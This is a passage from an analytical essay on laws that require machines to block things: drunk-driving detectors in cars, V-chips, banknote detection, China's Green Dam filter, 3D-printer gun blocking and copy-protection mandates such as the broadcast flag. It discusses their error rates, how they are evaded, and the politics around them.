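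The agency also hasn't settled what the car should do when the driver appears drunk. Preventing the car from moving is fairly safe in a driveway. But if a camera flags the driver as drunk after twenty minutes on a motorway, stopping in the lane could cause the crash that the device is supposed to prevent. Court-ordered breath interlocks can leave the engine running after a failed test because an authority sees the result afterwards.

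### The arithmetic of false blocks

NHTSA objects to current sensors mainly because they make too many mistakes. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 has an impaired driver.

If every car had a detector that was right 99.9% of the time, for drunk and sober drivers alike, the detectors would miss only about 127,000 of the 127 million impaired trips each year. But they would also wrongly block one in a thousand of the remaining 226.9 billion trips, or about 227 million a year and over 600,000 a day. That is close to one false block a year for each licensed driver in the country, and nearly two for every impaired trip stopped.

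| Accuracy for both groups | False blocks a year | Sober drivers stopped per 100 impaired drivers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.27 billion | 1,800 |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 179 |
| 99.99% | 22.7 million | 18 |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 2 |

NHTSA says that 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both drunk drivers missed and sober drivers wrongly blocked. Its own trip figures imply a much larger number, and the range it gives would fit an accuracy between 99.99% and 99.999%. The agency also says it knows of no technology that claims to come anywhere near 99.9%.

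A single accuracy figure makes the problem look harder in one respect. Most sober drivers have no alcohol in their blood, and a sensor should distinguish zero from 0.08% much more easily than 0.07% from 0.09%. Designers can also set the device to block less readily, though it would then miss more drunk drivers. The loss in safety may be modest. Distillery Trail's *Infrastructure Bill Requires Technology to End Drunk Driving by 2026* cites a finding that 68% of the crashes behind 2019's alcohol-impaired driving deaths involved a driver at 0.15% or higher, nearly twice the limit. A detector that reacted only at that level could still address a large part of the problem, but an alcohol sensor that did not react to drivers at 0.08% would not meet Section 24220.

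Testing a driver again after a failed reading would help too. If the errors were independent, a sober driver would fail twice in a row once in a million trips, or about 227,000 times a year across all drivers. But the errors probably would not be independent, because whatever caused the first one, such as hand sanitiser or a drunk passenger, would often still be there a minute later. Some drivers would therefore never be wrongly blocked, while a few might be blocked every week.

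### Ten thousand lives

Supporters of the law point first to the number of drunk-driving deaths. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or higher, about 30% of all American road deaths. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that the law will save more than 10,000 lives a year when fully implemented. The institute's earlier estimate was 9,400.

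These estimates of the possible effect assume a working device in practically every car. The figure of 10,000 is about 80% of the 12,429 deaths. Three years after the rule begins, when perhaps a fifth of cars would have the device, it would prevent closer to 2,000 deaths a year, and fewer if heavy drinkers tend to drive older cars. MADD's *10 Things to Know About the Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Provision* gives a higher estimate of more than 1,000 preventable deaths for every month of delay. At the 2023 level of deaths, that assumes the devices would prevent nearly every one.

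Supporters can answer concerns about error rates by saying that the law requires accuracy, so NHTSA could not lawfully require a sensor that stranded hundreds of thousands of sober people a day. This is a fair reply to fears that a bad device is about to arrive, but it also means that NHTSA can't require any device until sensors become far more accurate.

A stronger reply would weigh the harm from false blocks against the value of the lives saved. NHTSA values each death at about $14.1 million, so saving 10,000 lives a year is worth $141 billion, or roughly $620 for each of the 227 million false blocks. If the average false block did less harm than that, the detector could be worth having even at 99.9% accuracy, before counting the injuries it prevented or the price of the sensors. Waiting a minute and taking a second test would do far less than $620 of harm. A missed shift could cost more,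 and a driver stranded in a snowstorm or fleeing a violent partner might be injured or killed. An emergency override would prevent many of the worst cases, though a drunk driver could use it too.

Such a calculation would be unlikely to save the mandate politically, since nearly every driver would remember the morning the car refused to start.

### The "kill switch" fight

Opponents call the device a "kill switch". On social media this grew into a claim that the government would be able to turn off people's cars remotely from 2027. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* and Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, both disputed that claim in July. The law requires no remote switch and doesn't apply to cars already on the road, as The Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired* explains. The nickname is partly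 fair, though, because the law does require a car that can automatically prevent a person from driving.

Many critics have objections beyond the rumour. Representative Michael Cloud of Texas called the mandate a surveillance system that "treats every law abiding American driver as a suspect" (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*). That complaint does not apply to breath interlocks for convicted drivers. NHTSA lists privacy among the problems it still has to solve. European regulators addressed a similar worry about speed assistance by restricting what the system may record, and NHTSA could propose the same. Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* makes the more practical objection that simpler measures against drunk driving would be more cost-effective.

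Congress has so far neither repealed the mandate nor shown much enthusiasm for it. In January 2026 the House rejected an amendment by Thomas Massie of Kentucky to cut off money for the rule, by 268 votes to 164. Carscoops gives the breakdown: 160 Republicans and four Democrats voted to cut the money, while 57 Republicans joined 211 Democrats in keeping it. Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Burlison (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*, each proposed outright repeal that spring. Scott Perry of Pennsylvania has a separate bill to do so, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, and was still campaigning for it in July on grounds of privacy and cost, according to McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

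The opponents' best result came in June, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 for an amendment that Cloud offered with another Republican and a Democrat. It would deny money for the rule and provide only that the Transportation Secretary "may study" the technology. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reports that the committee then passed the whole spending bill by 34 to 27. MADD's chief executive, Stacey Stewart, called the amendment a victory for "years of inaccurate claims". A committee vote does not change the law, and a ban on spending would not repeal Section 24220, so a later Congress could still fund it.

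Perry also tried to remove a planned industry roundtable on impaired-driving technology from a large transport bill, but lost in committee 37 to 27, according to a list of amendments by AMPO (2026), an association of regional transport planners. The bill had not become law by mid-November. In *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, Wilson (2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the House transport committee from January 2027, does not intend to restart the bill from scratch.

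Democrats will control both houses from January, and only four of the 215 House Democrats who voted on Massie's amendment supported it, so repeal has probably become less likely. A rule isn't close either, because to meet the extended deadline of November 2027, NHTSA would have to propose a standard, consider public comments and finish it in less than a year, for sensors that no carmaker yet sells. Safety ratings may bring in such features before a rule does. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to count features against impaired driving towards its top award by 2030, which would let carmakers try weaker responses, such as a warning, before they are required to build cars that won't move for an impaired driver.

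## Machines that recognise forbidden content: V-chips, filters, copiers and printers

Some laws have required machines to recognise forbidden content, such as a violent television programme, a pornographic picture or the design of a gun. This is easy when somebody has already labelled the content, because the machine only has to read the label. Without a label, the machine has to classify the content itself, and its mistakes are much harder to predict.

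### A rating sent with the picture

Because of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, every new American television with a screen of 13 inches or more has had a V-chip since January 2000. The V stands for "ViewControl", the inventor's name for the device, not "violence", according to *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (Figliola, 2007), a report for Congress. Parents use the remote control to enter a password and choose which ratings to block. Broadcasters send each programme's rating as a code with the picture, and the chip compares it with the parents' choices.

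Congress left the ratings to the television industry. Executives feared losing viewers and advertising, but under political pressure they agreed to create ratings at a meeting with President Clinton in February 1996. The first ratings, in January 1997, gave only an age group, from TV-Y for all children up to a category for adults. Critics complained that this didn't tell parents what was wrong with a programme. That October most of the industry added letters for sex (S), violence (V), coarse language (L) and suggestive dialogue (D), plus FV for fantasy violence in children's programmes. NBC was still using only the age groups in 2000. News and sport carry no ratings.

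Few parents used the V-chip. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *New V-Chip and TV Ratings Study Release* (2001) found that 40% of parents owned a television with one, and that 17% of those owners, or 7% of all parents, were using it. In the foundation's 2004 survey, 15% of all parents had used it, roughly double the 2001 share. Those users made up 42% of parents who knew they had a V-chip, but comparing that with the earlier 17% probably exaggerates the change, because the 2004 figure leaves out parents who owned one without knowing it.

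These surveys don't distinguish parents who didn't want the chip from those who couldn't work it. *Parents’ Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children’s Television Use*, by Jordan and Woodard, describes an experiment in Philadelphia that gives a better idea. Starting in November 1999, researchers gave V-chip televisions to 110 families with children aged seven to ten, without revealing what they were studying. They explained the ratings to 58 of the mothers and taught them to program the chip. They showed the other 52 families the parental controls only as one of several features, including the colour settings and the sleep timer. A further 40 families received money instead of a television.

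Over the next year, 36% of the trained families and 23% of the untrained ones tried the chip. Five of the families who received money got a V-chip set on their own, and none of them used the chip, but that is too small a group to draw much from. By the end of the year, only nine of the 110 families (8%) had the chip switched on. The share was 10% among the trained families and 6% among the others, so training had made little difference.

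The chip was hard to use. Parents had to get through at least five menus, which disappeared if the parents took too long, and then lock their choices with a password. Several missed this step and never realised that the chip was off. Ten families tried the chip and couldn't get it to work, and 35% said their television had no such feature, even though the researchers had told them about it. But many parents just didn't want it. Among the 77 families who never tried the chip, 32% said they didn't need it and another 23% said they trusted their children.

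The researchers later programmed the chip for 28 of the families, who agreed to leave it on for a month. The mothers gave it a median score of 8 out of 10, and 16 thought they would very likely keep using it. They were probably keener than most, since they had agreed to the trial. The chip also placed few limits on their children's viewing, because most families blocked only the highest ratings and the children's favourite programmes were still available. A determined child could use another television, as the average family had four.

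In 2007 the Federal Communications Commission concluded that the V-chip and the ratings were of "limited effectiveness" in protecting children from television violence. Supporters of an optional tool can answer that it doesn't need many users to be worth having. In the 2004 survey, 61% of the parents who had used the chip called it very useful, and a household that never switches it on loses only the small cost of the part. Optional tools can also protect free speech. OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam* notes that when American courts rejected broad compulsory internet filtering, they pointed to filters that families install themselves as a comparable protection that burdens speech less.

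That defence works for parents who considered the chip and decided against it, but not for those who tried and failed to turn it on or never found out they had it. A simpler menu would have helped the second group more than a stricter law.

### Marks on banknotes

Colour copiers and image software also look for a label, but most users never notice. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings, spaced so that a machine can find them at any angle. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found that a colour copier would not copy notes with this pattern. He called it the EURion constellation, after the euro and Orion.

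Image programs use a separate detector that an association of central banks developed and supplies to manufacturers. The banks keep its workings secret. Adobe added the detector to Photoshop in 2003 and acknowledged doing so in early 2004, after customers found that the program wouldn't open their scans of banknotes.

Banknote detection spread largely through agreement between central banks and manufacturers, without a general mandate. Only a few companies made most of the world's colour copiers and image programs, and none wanted a reputation for helping forgers. The central banks also designed both the marks and the software detector, which was the difficult part. Customers had little reason to object, since few need to copy banknotes.

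Software that detects banknotes sometimes blocks legal uses. American law allows colour pictures of dollar bills if they are one-sided and much larger or smaller than the real thing, but a program that won't open a scan of a bill blocks it whatever size the artist plans to print. Artists can usually get a picture some other way, so the harm is small.

It's hard to say how much forgery the detectors prevent. Digital printing accounted for under 1% of the counterfeit notes found in the United States in 1995 and about 60% in 2013. The detectors didn't keep amateurs out, though there might have been more fakes without them, because printers became far cheaper and better in those years. Some software has never included detectors. Central banks don't depend on them, because a printed copy lacks the watermark, the security thread and the feel of the paper, and a shop assistant may notice.

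A forger is also limited in how much he can change, because the fake has to look like a real note. Altering the picture enough to fool a detector may make the note too unconvincing to pass as real.

### A filter for every new computer

Pornographic websites rarely carry a reliable label, so a filter has to identify them itself. In May 2009 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told manufacturers that every new personal computer sold from 1 July must come with Green Dam Youth Escort, a program that was supposed to protect children. The government spent 40 million yuan on a one-year licence.

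*Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, 2009) describes how Green Dam decided what to block. It checked web addresses against lists, some of which seemed to come from an American filter called CyberSitter. It reportedly checked pictures for large areas of skin colour, with an exception for close-ups of faces. It also monitored what people typed in other programs, and closed any program in which it found a banned phrase. These phrases included obscenities and references to political topics, such as the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong.

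Green Dam's picture filter worked poorly. Testers from the OpenNet Initiative, which studies internet censorship, browsed many pornographic sites, and the only picture they saw it block was a photograph of a face in a news article. Li, Chan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Analysis of the Green Dam Youth Escort Software* that the filter caught pornographic pictures of light-skinned people more often than those of dark-skinned people. None of these researchers measured an error rate, but their examples show that a patch of colour is a poor guide to what a picture contains.

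Green Dam's text filter could make a computer almost unusable. Browsers suggest addresses from their history as the user types, and the filter reacted to a banned address in the suggestions as if the user had entered it. If someone had once visited a Falun Gong site, typing the letter "f" could close the whole browser. Typing a banned phrase into Microsoft Word closed Word as well, sometimes after a delay, and any unsaved work was lost. Li and colleagues found that even a parent with the administrator's password couldn't see or change the banned phrases.

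An update that June removed nearly all of the program's pornography filtering but left the political and religious filtering in place, though the OpenNet Initiative thought this was probably a mistake.

Green Dam also exposed its users to attack. Within 12 hours of testing, Wolchok and colleagues found programming errors that would let any website a user visited take control of the computer. The developers fixed the first error in days, but the team found another in the new version in about an hour. Such errors are common in software, but the order would have put the same ones on every new computer in the country. Users could also avoid the filter by accident, since Chinese testers whose results appeared on Global Voices found that it had no effect in the Firefox browser.

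On 30 June, a day before the deadline, the ministry postponed the order indefinitely without giving a reason. By then the program had attracted ridicule at home, a legal challenge from a Beijing lawyer and extensive foreign press coverage. In August the minister said that developers were fixing bugs and that the plan would go ahead, perhaps with better software, after the government had considered public comments. The requirement for all new computers never took effect. Li and colleagues report that Green Dam remained available as a free download, and that schools, internet cafés and other public places installed it.

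Better software might have saved the order, but the makers of a single compulsory product had little reason to improve it. American law instead requires schools and libraries to filter harmful material if they want certain federal funds. They can choose among competing filters, and librarians can turn the filter off for an adult. That law was also controversial, but it survived in court.

Green Dam would have come switched on, although owners could uninstall it. Because people tend to keep default settings, it would probably have been active on far more machines than the V-chip was. Errors matter much more in a filter that is on by default, because they also affect people who never chose to use it.

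### Printers that refuse to make guns

A 3D printer builds an object by laying down thin layers of material, usually plastic. People use 3D printers to make toys, spare parts and prosthetic limbs, and some use them to make guns without serial numbers, which police find hard to trace. In 2026 New York and California became the first American states to pass laws meant to make the printers block attempts to print guns.

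New York's law came first, in May. The text, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, also covers computer-controlled machines that cut a shape out of a block. Before each job, the machine must check that the file would not produce a gun, an unfinished frame, another major component or a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. A working group has a year to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to write the rules. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* estimates that nothing will take effect until about 2029. If the group decides that the technology isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group decides that it is.

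California's law, signed on 26 September, is weaker than the version that drew most of the public debate. In June the bill would have banned the sale of printers without blocking technology from December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), omits both the crime and the fixed date. Manufacturers' duty now depends on whether ASTM International, a private standards organisation, publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible. If it does, the state's Department of Justice has two years to issue its own requirements, and manufacturers must comply a year after that. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking for one.

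This resembles the trigger in New Jersey's old smart gun law, which gave gun owners a reason to keep one product out of shops. Printer manufacturers who dislike the California law now have a reason to discourage an ASTM standard. Companies that sell shape-matching software have a reason to support one, so it isn't clear which side will win.

Washington considered a similar mandate, but the bill died in March (BillTrack50, *WA HB2321*, 2026). The legislature instead passed a separate bill about people's intent to make guns. According to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*, that bill will not notably affect normal use of the printers.

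### What the printer would have to recognise

A 3D-printed object starts as a digital model. A program called a slicer cuts the model into layers and turns them into a list of movements for the printer, such as going from one point to another while pushing out plastic. The printer follows the list without any representation of the finished object. In an example from EFF, a digital-rights group, a simple rectangular part took 173,490 lines of instructions.

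A detector inside the printer would have to reconstruct the object from those movements, and EFF argues that the small computers in many printers can't do this. The manufacturer could send each file to a remote server for checking, which would expose customers' designs and require an internet connection. Or it could put the detector in the slicer and build a printer that accepts instructions only from that slicer. This seems more practical, but it ties the owner to one company's software.

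The detector then has to decide what counts as a gun. The simplest method is to look for exact copies of known files, which should cause very few false blocks. New York's law allows the state to build a library of such files, including scans of seized guns. But exact matching misses a file that has been changed even slightly, so the software also has to compare shapes. An employee of Physna, a company that sells such software, told ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) that searching by shape is mature and ready for this job. The head of the Association of 3D Printing told the same reporter that his group supports the legislation but that "it's not going to work".

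Techniques for finding similar shapes are well developed, but it is harder to tell whether an object that resembles a gun part actually is one. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* quotes Phillip Torrone of the electronics company Adafruit, who points out that pipes, blocks and brackets share shapes with gun components. Film props and toys may look even more like guns. California exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, but this exemption doesn't cover a parent printing a toy.

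Gun makers can also change their designs. A printed part has to work, but unlike a forged banknote, it doesn't have to look like the original. EFF expects people to alter shapes slightly, or to print unfinished or heavily decorated parts and correct them by hand. When a printer refuses a job, its owner also learns that this version failed and can try another. If a detector caught 95% of altered designs and each attempt were independent, the probability that at least one of twenty attempts would get through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a good detector might catch every variation on one design. But only one person has to succeed, because everyone else can download the result.

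Once the state found the new design, it could add it to the library. For this reason, California's June draft would have required detectors to take regular updates. It also called for limits on both missed guns and false blocks. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the draft expressly did not demand a perfect success rate. That was sensible, but the final law leaves all these details to the department.

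An imperfect detector could still stop some people. Someone curious who downloads a well-known file may well give up if it won't print. Someone who makes dozens of guns has much more reason to look for an altered file or keep an old printer. The bill's sponsor, Everytown for Gun Safety, listed several recent arrests, including that of a San Jose teenager who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. There are already over 3 million printers in the world. Once it took effect, California's ban would also cover secondhand sales, but not printers people already own.

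### Firmware that anyone can rewrite

Many hobbyists' 3D printers run on firmware (the basic software that controls the machine) that volunteers write and anyone can change. An owner who can replace the firmware can remove a detector that depends on it. Schneier (2026), in *3D Printer Surveillance*, compares the plan to copy protection, which also tries to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing.

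Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reports EFF's argument that the earlier California bill would in effect have made independent firmware a crime. This overstated the June text, which punished owners only if they disabled the block to make guns, and which required the department to consider designs compatible with open-source software.

The final law has no such penalty, but manufacturers still face the same problem. It defines blocking technology as "capable of ensuring" that the printer starts no job until a detector has cleared the file. A printer that accepts any firmware arguably can't ensure this. If the department reads the definition strictly, manufacturers will have to lock their machines, and hobbyists will be unable to repair or improve them. Under a loose reading, anyone can remove the block by installing other firmware.

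### Who supplies the signal and who wants the block

| Device | Who supplies the signal | Who benefits from blocking |
|---|---|---|
| V-chip | Broadcasters, who may lose viewers | Parents who want help |
| Banknote detector | Central banks | Central banks and people who use cash |
| Green Dam | Nobody for most content; the program judged words and pictures | Censors, and some parents |
| 3D printer block | Nobody; software compares shapes with known guns | The public, but rarely the printer's owner |

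Central banks are best placed to mark content for machines to recognise, because they design the notes and want them to be recognised. Broadcasters could attach a signal just as easily, but they might lose viewers if they rated a programme strictly, so the V-chip depended on labels from companies with a reason to be lenient. The same conflict of interest can affect copy-control signals in recordings and the marks that AI companies add to generated images. People who share illegal gun designs have no reason to label them, and a law can do little to make them do so.

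Another problem with the printer block is that it restricts the printer's owner, who may then want to remove it. A parent who switches on a V-chip, by contrast, is restricting a child, much as a trucking company restricts its drivers with a speed limiter, and has both the password and a reason to keep the device working. A hobbyist who never prints a gun will notice the detector only when it rejects a harmless part such as a bracket or keeps him from using the slicing software he prefers. He may then replace the firmware for reasons unrelated to guns, which also removes the block for anyone who uses the printer later.

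## Copy protection required by law

Record companies and film studios have as good a reason as central banks to mark what they publish so that machines can recognise it. But people buy recorders to copy things, so a manufacturer that includes a copy block sells a worse recorder than its competitors do. From the 1980s onward, the two industries therefore pressed the American government to require every manufacturer to include one.

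The first proposal concerned digital audio tape. Each copy of an ordinary cassette has more hiss than the last, but a digital copy sounds almost exactly like the original, and so does a copy of that copy. In 1987 the Reagan administration proposed that digital tape recorders contain a detector designed by CBS Records. Record companies would remove a narrow band of frequencies from their music, and a recorder that detected the gap would stop recording.

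Congressional committees asked government engineers to test the copy prevention device for digital audio tape first, and lobbyists from both sides of the dispute agreed to pay for the work. *Evaluation of A Copy Prevention Method for Digital Audio Tape Systems* (Bell, Stenbakken and colleagues, 1988) found that the device failed to block about half of the tracks marked to prevent copying. It also blocked 16 of 502 unmarked tracks (3%). Those 16 tracks came from 10 of the 54 discs tested, so somebody copying a whole collection would have had trouble with nearly one disc in five. Some listeners could hear the marking in some pieces. The engineers also built circuits for five bypasses, at a cost of roughly $100, and all five worked. Congress did not adopt the device.

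### Copies, but no copies of copies

The record and electronics industries then negotiated a weaker system that both could accept. *Technical Reference Document for the Digital Audio Tape Recorder Act of 1990* (Waxman, 1990) presented their joint specifications to the House of Representatives, and Congress required the system in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

The Serial Copy Management System uses two pieces of data that accompany the music without altering it. One indicates whether anyone claims copyright, and the other indicates whether the source is an original, such as a shop-bought disc, or already a copy. The recorder uses both to determine whether to record, and writes new data onto the tape.

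| Data from the source | What the recorder does | How it marks the new copy |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright claimed, original | Records | Copyright claimed, not original |
| Copyright claimed, not original | Refuses | No copy made |
| No copyright claimed | Records | No copyright claimed |
| No data | Records | Copyright claimed, original |

Someone who owned a compact disc could therefore tape it for a friend, or make a hundred tapes from the same disc, but the friend could not make a digital copy of the tape. The system stopped digital copying after the first round. Without it, if the owner and everyone who received a copy each made three copies, the fifth round alone would add 243.

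The last row of the table covers sources such as vinyl records and microphones. Recorders couldn't identify who owned music from these sources, so they treated it all as copyrighted and allowed one further generation of copies. This blocked some legitimate copying, because musicians who taped their own band on a consumer machine could make digital copies of that tape but not of those copies, even though they owned the music.

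The rest of the Act (*Chapter 10. Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media* of the copyright code) resembles a settlement between the two industries. Manufacturers and importers pay copyright owners 2% of the price of each recorder, within limits, and 3% of the price of blank media. In return, copyright owners may not sue people for copying music at home for noncommercial use. The Act also bans devices and services whose main purpose is to bypass the system, with damages of up to $2,500 per device.

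Recorder manufacturers had little reason to evade rules their own industry had helped write. It's hard to say whether the system prevented much copying, because digital tape never became common in American homes.

### How the computer escaped

The Act applied only to machines whose recording function was designed or marketed mainly for copying digital music. It didn't cover computers, which could copy music but had other main purposes. In 1992 this gap seemed small, because the music on one compact disc would have filled hundreds of floppy disks. A few years later the MP3 format shrank music files to about a twelfth of their size, and people began to trade songs over the internet.

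In 1998 record companies tried to stop Diamond Multimedia from selling the Rio, a pocket player that held about an hour of music copied from a computer. They argued that the Rio was a digital recorder without the required copy controls. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc.* (1999).

The Ninth Circuit based its decision on the Act's definitions. A device was a digital audio recorder only if it could copy a "digital musical recording", either directly or from a transmission such as a radio broadcast. The Act defined such a recording as an object containing sounds and little else. The Rio copied from a hard disk, which also held programs and documents, so the Act didn't cover it. The trial judge had warned that this reading would make the law ineffective, because any manufacturer could avoid it by sending the music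 through a computer first. The Ninth Circuit accepted that this might be true, but held that Congress seemed to have created the loophole deliberately.

Adding the copy controls would have achieved nothing, because MP3 files generally carried no copyright data. A Rio with the system would have followed the last row of the table and recorded them. The court described such files as "laundered" by passing through a computer. The Rio also could not send its files to another device, so in that respect it was more restrictive than the recorders the Act allowed.

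The mandate lost its purpose when listeners moved to computers, which the law exempted, so nobody had to break the copy codes. This fits Wu's account of avoidance. Congress could have covered computers in 1992, but it would then have had to overcome the computer industry's opposition as well, and the failure of a later bill that tried to cover them suggests that the Act might not have passed.

### A signal that spoils the videotape

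Analogue video recorders couldn't read digital codes, so studios instead used a commercial system called Macrovision. It exploits the automatic gain control, a circuit that most video recorders already had, which measures the strength of the incoming signal and adjusts the recording level to suit it. Macrovision adds misleading pulses to a part of the signal that doesn't appear on the screen, so a television shows the film normally, but the recorder sets the wrong level and makes a badly distorted copy.

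A recorder with a different circuit might make a good copy despite this method, even if its designers had never meant to defeat the protection. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998 closed this gap. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, manufacturers could not redesign an existing model to stop responding to the signal. From April 2000, practically every new analogue recorder for home use had to respond, either by not recording the film or by producing a distorted copy.

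Studios had to accept limits in return. They could use the signal on films sold on cassette and on pay-per-view programmes, but not to stop people taping ordinary television. On subscription channels, viewers could make a first copy, and the signal could block only copies of that copy. The rule also exempted professional machines and secondhand recorders.

This mandate required few changes from manufacturers, since most of their machines already complied. It probably made casual copying of rented films harder, but any benefit was short-lived because digital discs and recorders soon replaced videotape. The requirement is still in the copyright code, although most people no longer own the machines it governs.

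### The Hollings bill

Ernest Hollings, the South Carolina Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, cited the video recorder rule as a precedent at a Senate hearing in February 2002. The next month he introduced a far broader bill, the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002). It would have covered nearly any hardware or software that copied, played or retrieved copyrighted works in digital form, including ordinary computers.

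The bill would have given manufacturers, consumer groups and copyright owners a year to agree on a security standard, after which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would decide whether they had succeeded, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2002). If they had not, the FCC would choose a standard itself and make it compulsory, according to *S. 2048*, a summary by USENIX, an association of computing professionals. It would be illegal to sell a device without the standard or to remove the protection from one. USENIX also warned that the law would probably ban open-source media players, which raise the same difficulty as 3D printers with replaceable firmware.

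Hollings thought the industries could settle on a standard if Congress gave them a push. The computer industry did not want this. CCIA (2002), a trade association, said the bill would freeze innovation and do nothing to prevent illegal copying. The bill did not pass.

The 1992 Act passed because it exempted computers, but that exemption later made it ineffective. The Hollings bill would have covered computers, which turned one of the country's largest industries against it.

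### The broadcast flag

The FCC tried a narrower version for television. Free digital broadcasts are unencrypted, and studios said they would move their best programmes to pay channels if viewers could put perfect copies on the internet. In November 2003 the FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003) ordered manufacturers to make digital receivers respond to a "broadcast flag", a short code that a station could include with a programme. The order covered equipment made from 1 July 2005, including computer parts that could receive television.

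When a receiver detected the flag, it could send the programme only to certain outputs, such as a digital connection with approved copy protection. People could still record programmes and watch them at home, but the flag was meant to stop them from distributing the recordings to the public over the internet. Stations did not have to use the flag, but two commissioners objected that the rule let stations put it on material in the public domain.

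The FCC conceded in its order that the threat was "not imminent". One commenter calculated that uploading an hour of high-definition television over an ordinary home connection could take four days. The FCC wanted to act before millions of people owned receivers that ignored the flag, and the music industry's troubles made its concern reasonable. But the flag had obvious gaps, and the film industry itself called it a "speed bump". Receivers sold before the deadline would not respond to it, and TV Technology's *The Impact of the FCC's Broadcast Flag on Demodulation* lists an analogue output among those a marked programme could still use.

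Libraries and consumer groups sued. To show that the rule would harm them, they described a university library in North Carolina that put short clips from a Spanish-language talk show online for students in a distance-learning course. Nobody disputed that this was lawful, but the flag would probably have blocked it.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the broadcast flag rule on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before it was due to take effect. In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, the court held that Congress had let the FCC regulate receivers only while they were receiving a broadcast, but the flag controlled what they did with the broadcast afterwards. The judges did not decide whether the flag was a good idea or conflicted with copyright law.

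The Cato Institute's *Broadcast Flag Burning* reported that supporters promised to ask Congress for the missing authority. Congress never granted it. American stations completed the switch to digital in 2009 without the flag, and the main networks kept showing popular drama and live sport for free. A good deal of expensive drama later moved to subscription services, but studios had other reasons to favor those services, so this is weak support for the FCC's prediction.

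### Punishing the bypass instead

The 1998 Act, by contrast, mainly let publishers choose their own copy protection and punished people who got around it. Apart from the rule on analogue recorders, it expressly did not require electronics or computer manufacturers to respond to any particular protection. This kind of anti-circumvention law supports a constraint without requiring anybody to install one. Clean air laws both require emission controls and punish people who tamper with them.

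The U.S. Code prohibits bypassing a protection that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. It also prohibits selling or giving away tools made mainly for bypassing such protection, or protection that restricts copying. The ban on tools matters more in practice, because one seller can supply thousands of people who couldn't make the tools themselves.

In an early case, film studios sued people who had posted DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs, online. A judge barred the defendants from posting or linking to it, and an appeals court upheld the order, according to the course materials in *Internet Law 2006* (2006). People copied the program to other websites anyway, and some printed it on T-shirts. The law has been more effective against companies. In 2004 a court stopped 321 Studios from selling its DVD-copying software, and the company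 closed that year.

Bypassing a digital lock can be illegal even when the purpose is lawful, such as quoting a film in a lecture or repairing a tractor. Congress therefore told the Librarian of Congress to consider exemptions every three years. Each exemption lasts only until the next round, when its supporters have to ask for it again. Exemptions also don't cover the sale of bypassing tools, so companies may not be legally allowed to help people do what an exemption permits.

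The exemption process can be awkward, as it was for mobile phones. The Librarian of Congress had allowed owners to unlock their phones to switch networks, but narrowed that exemption in 2012. Congress had to pass a law in 2014 to restore it and to let owners have someone else unlock their phones.

In the most recent completed round, in October 2024, the Librarian allowed people to bypass locks to repair commercial food equipment in shops and restaurants, such as ice cream machines, but refused a broader exemption for industrial machinery. Another new exemption lets vehicle owners access the data their vehicles produce. The Librarian also refused an exemption for researchers who test generative AI systems for bias and similar faults, because the Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would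 not change.

The Act's permanent exceptions for research are conditional. People studying encryption must first try in good faith to get permission, and a court may consider their training and how they published their results. In 2001 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a paper on weaknesses in a music protection scheme after the scheme's backers sent a letter raising the possibility of legal action. They presented it a few months later, after going to court themselves. Later exemptions have given security researchers more freedom. Still, a law that discourages people from examining a constraint makes its faults harder to find, and Green Dam showed how serious such faults can be.

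### One copy for everybody

In 2002, Biddle, England and two other Microsoft employees explained in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* why copy protection was unlikely to stop copying. They used "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from passing tapes to friends to file-sharing networks. They assumed that a few buyers of any mass-market product will manage to copy it, that people will share copies they find interesting, and that these people have fast connections to one another. If so, protection that stops nearly everyone is not enough, because the few who get past it can supply the rest.

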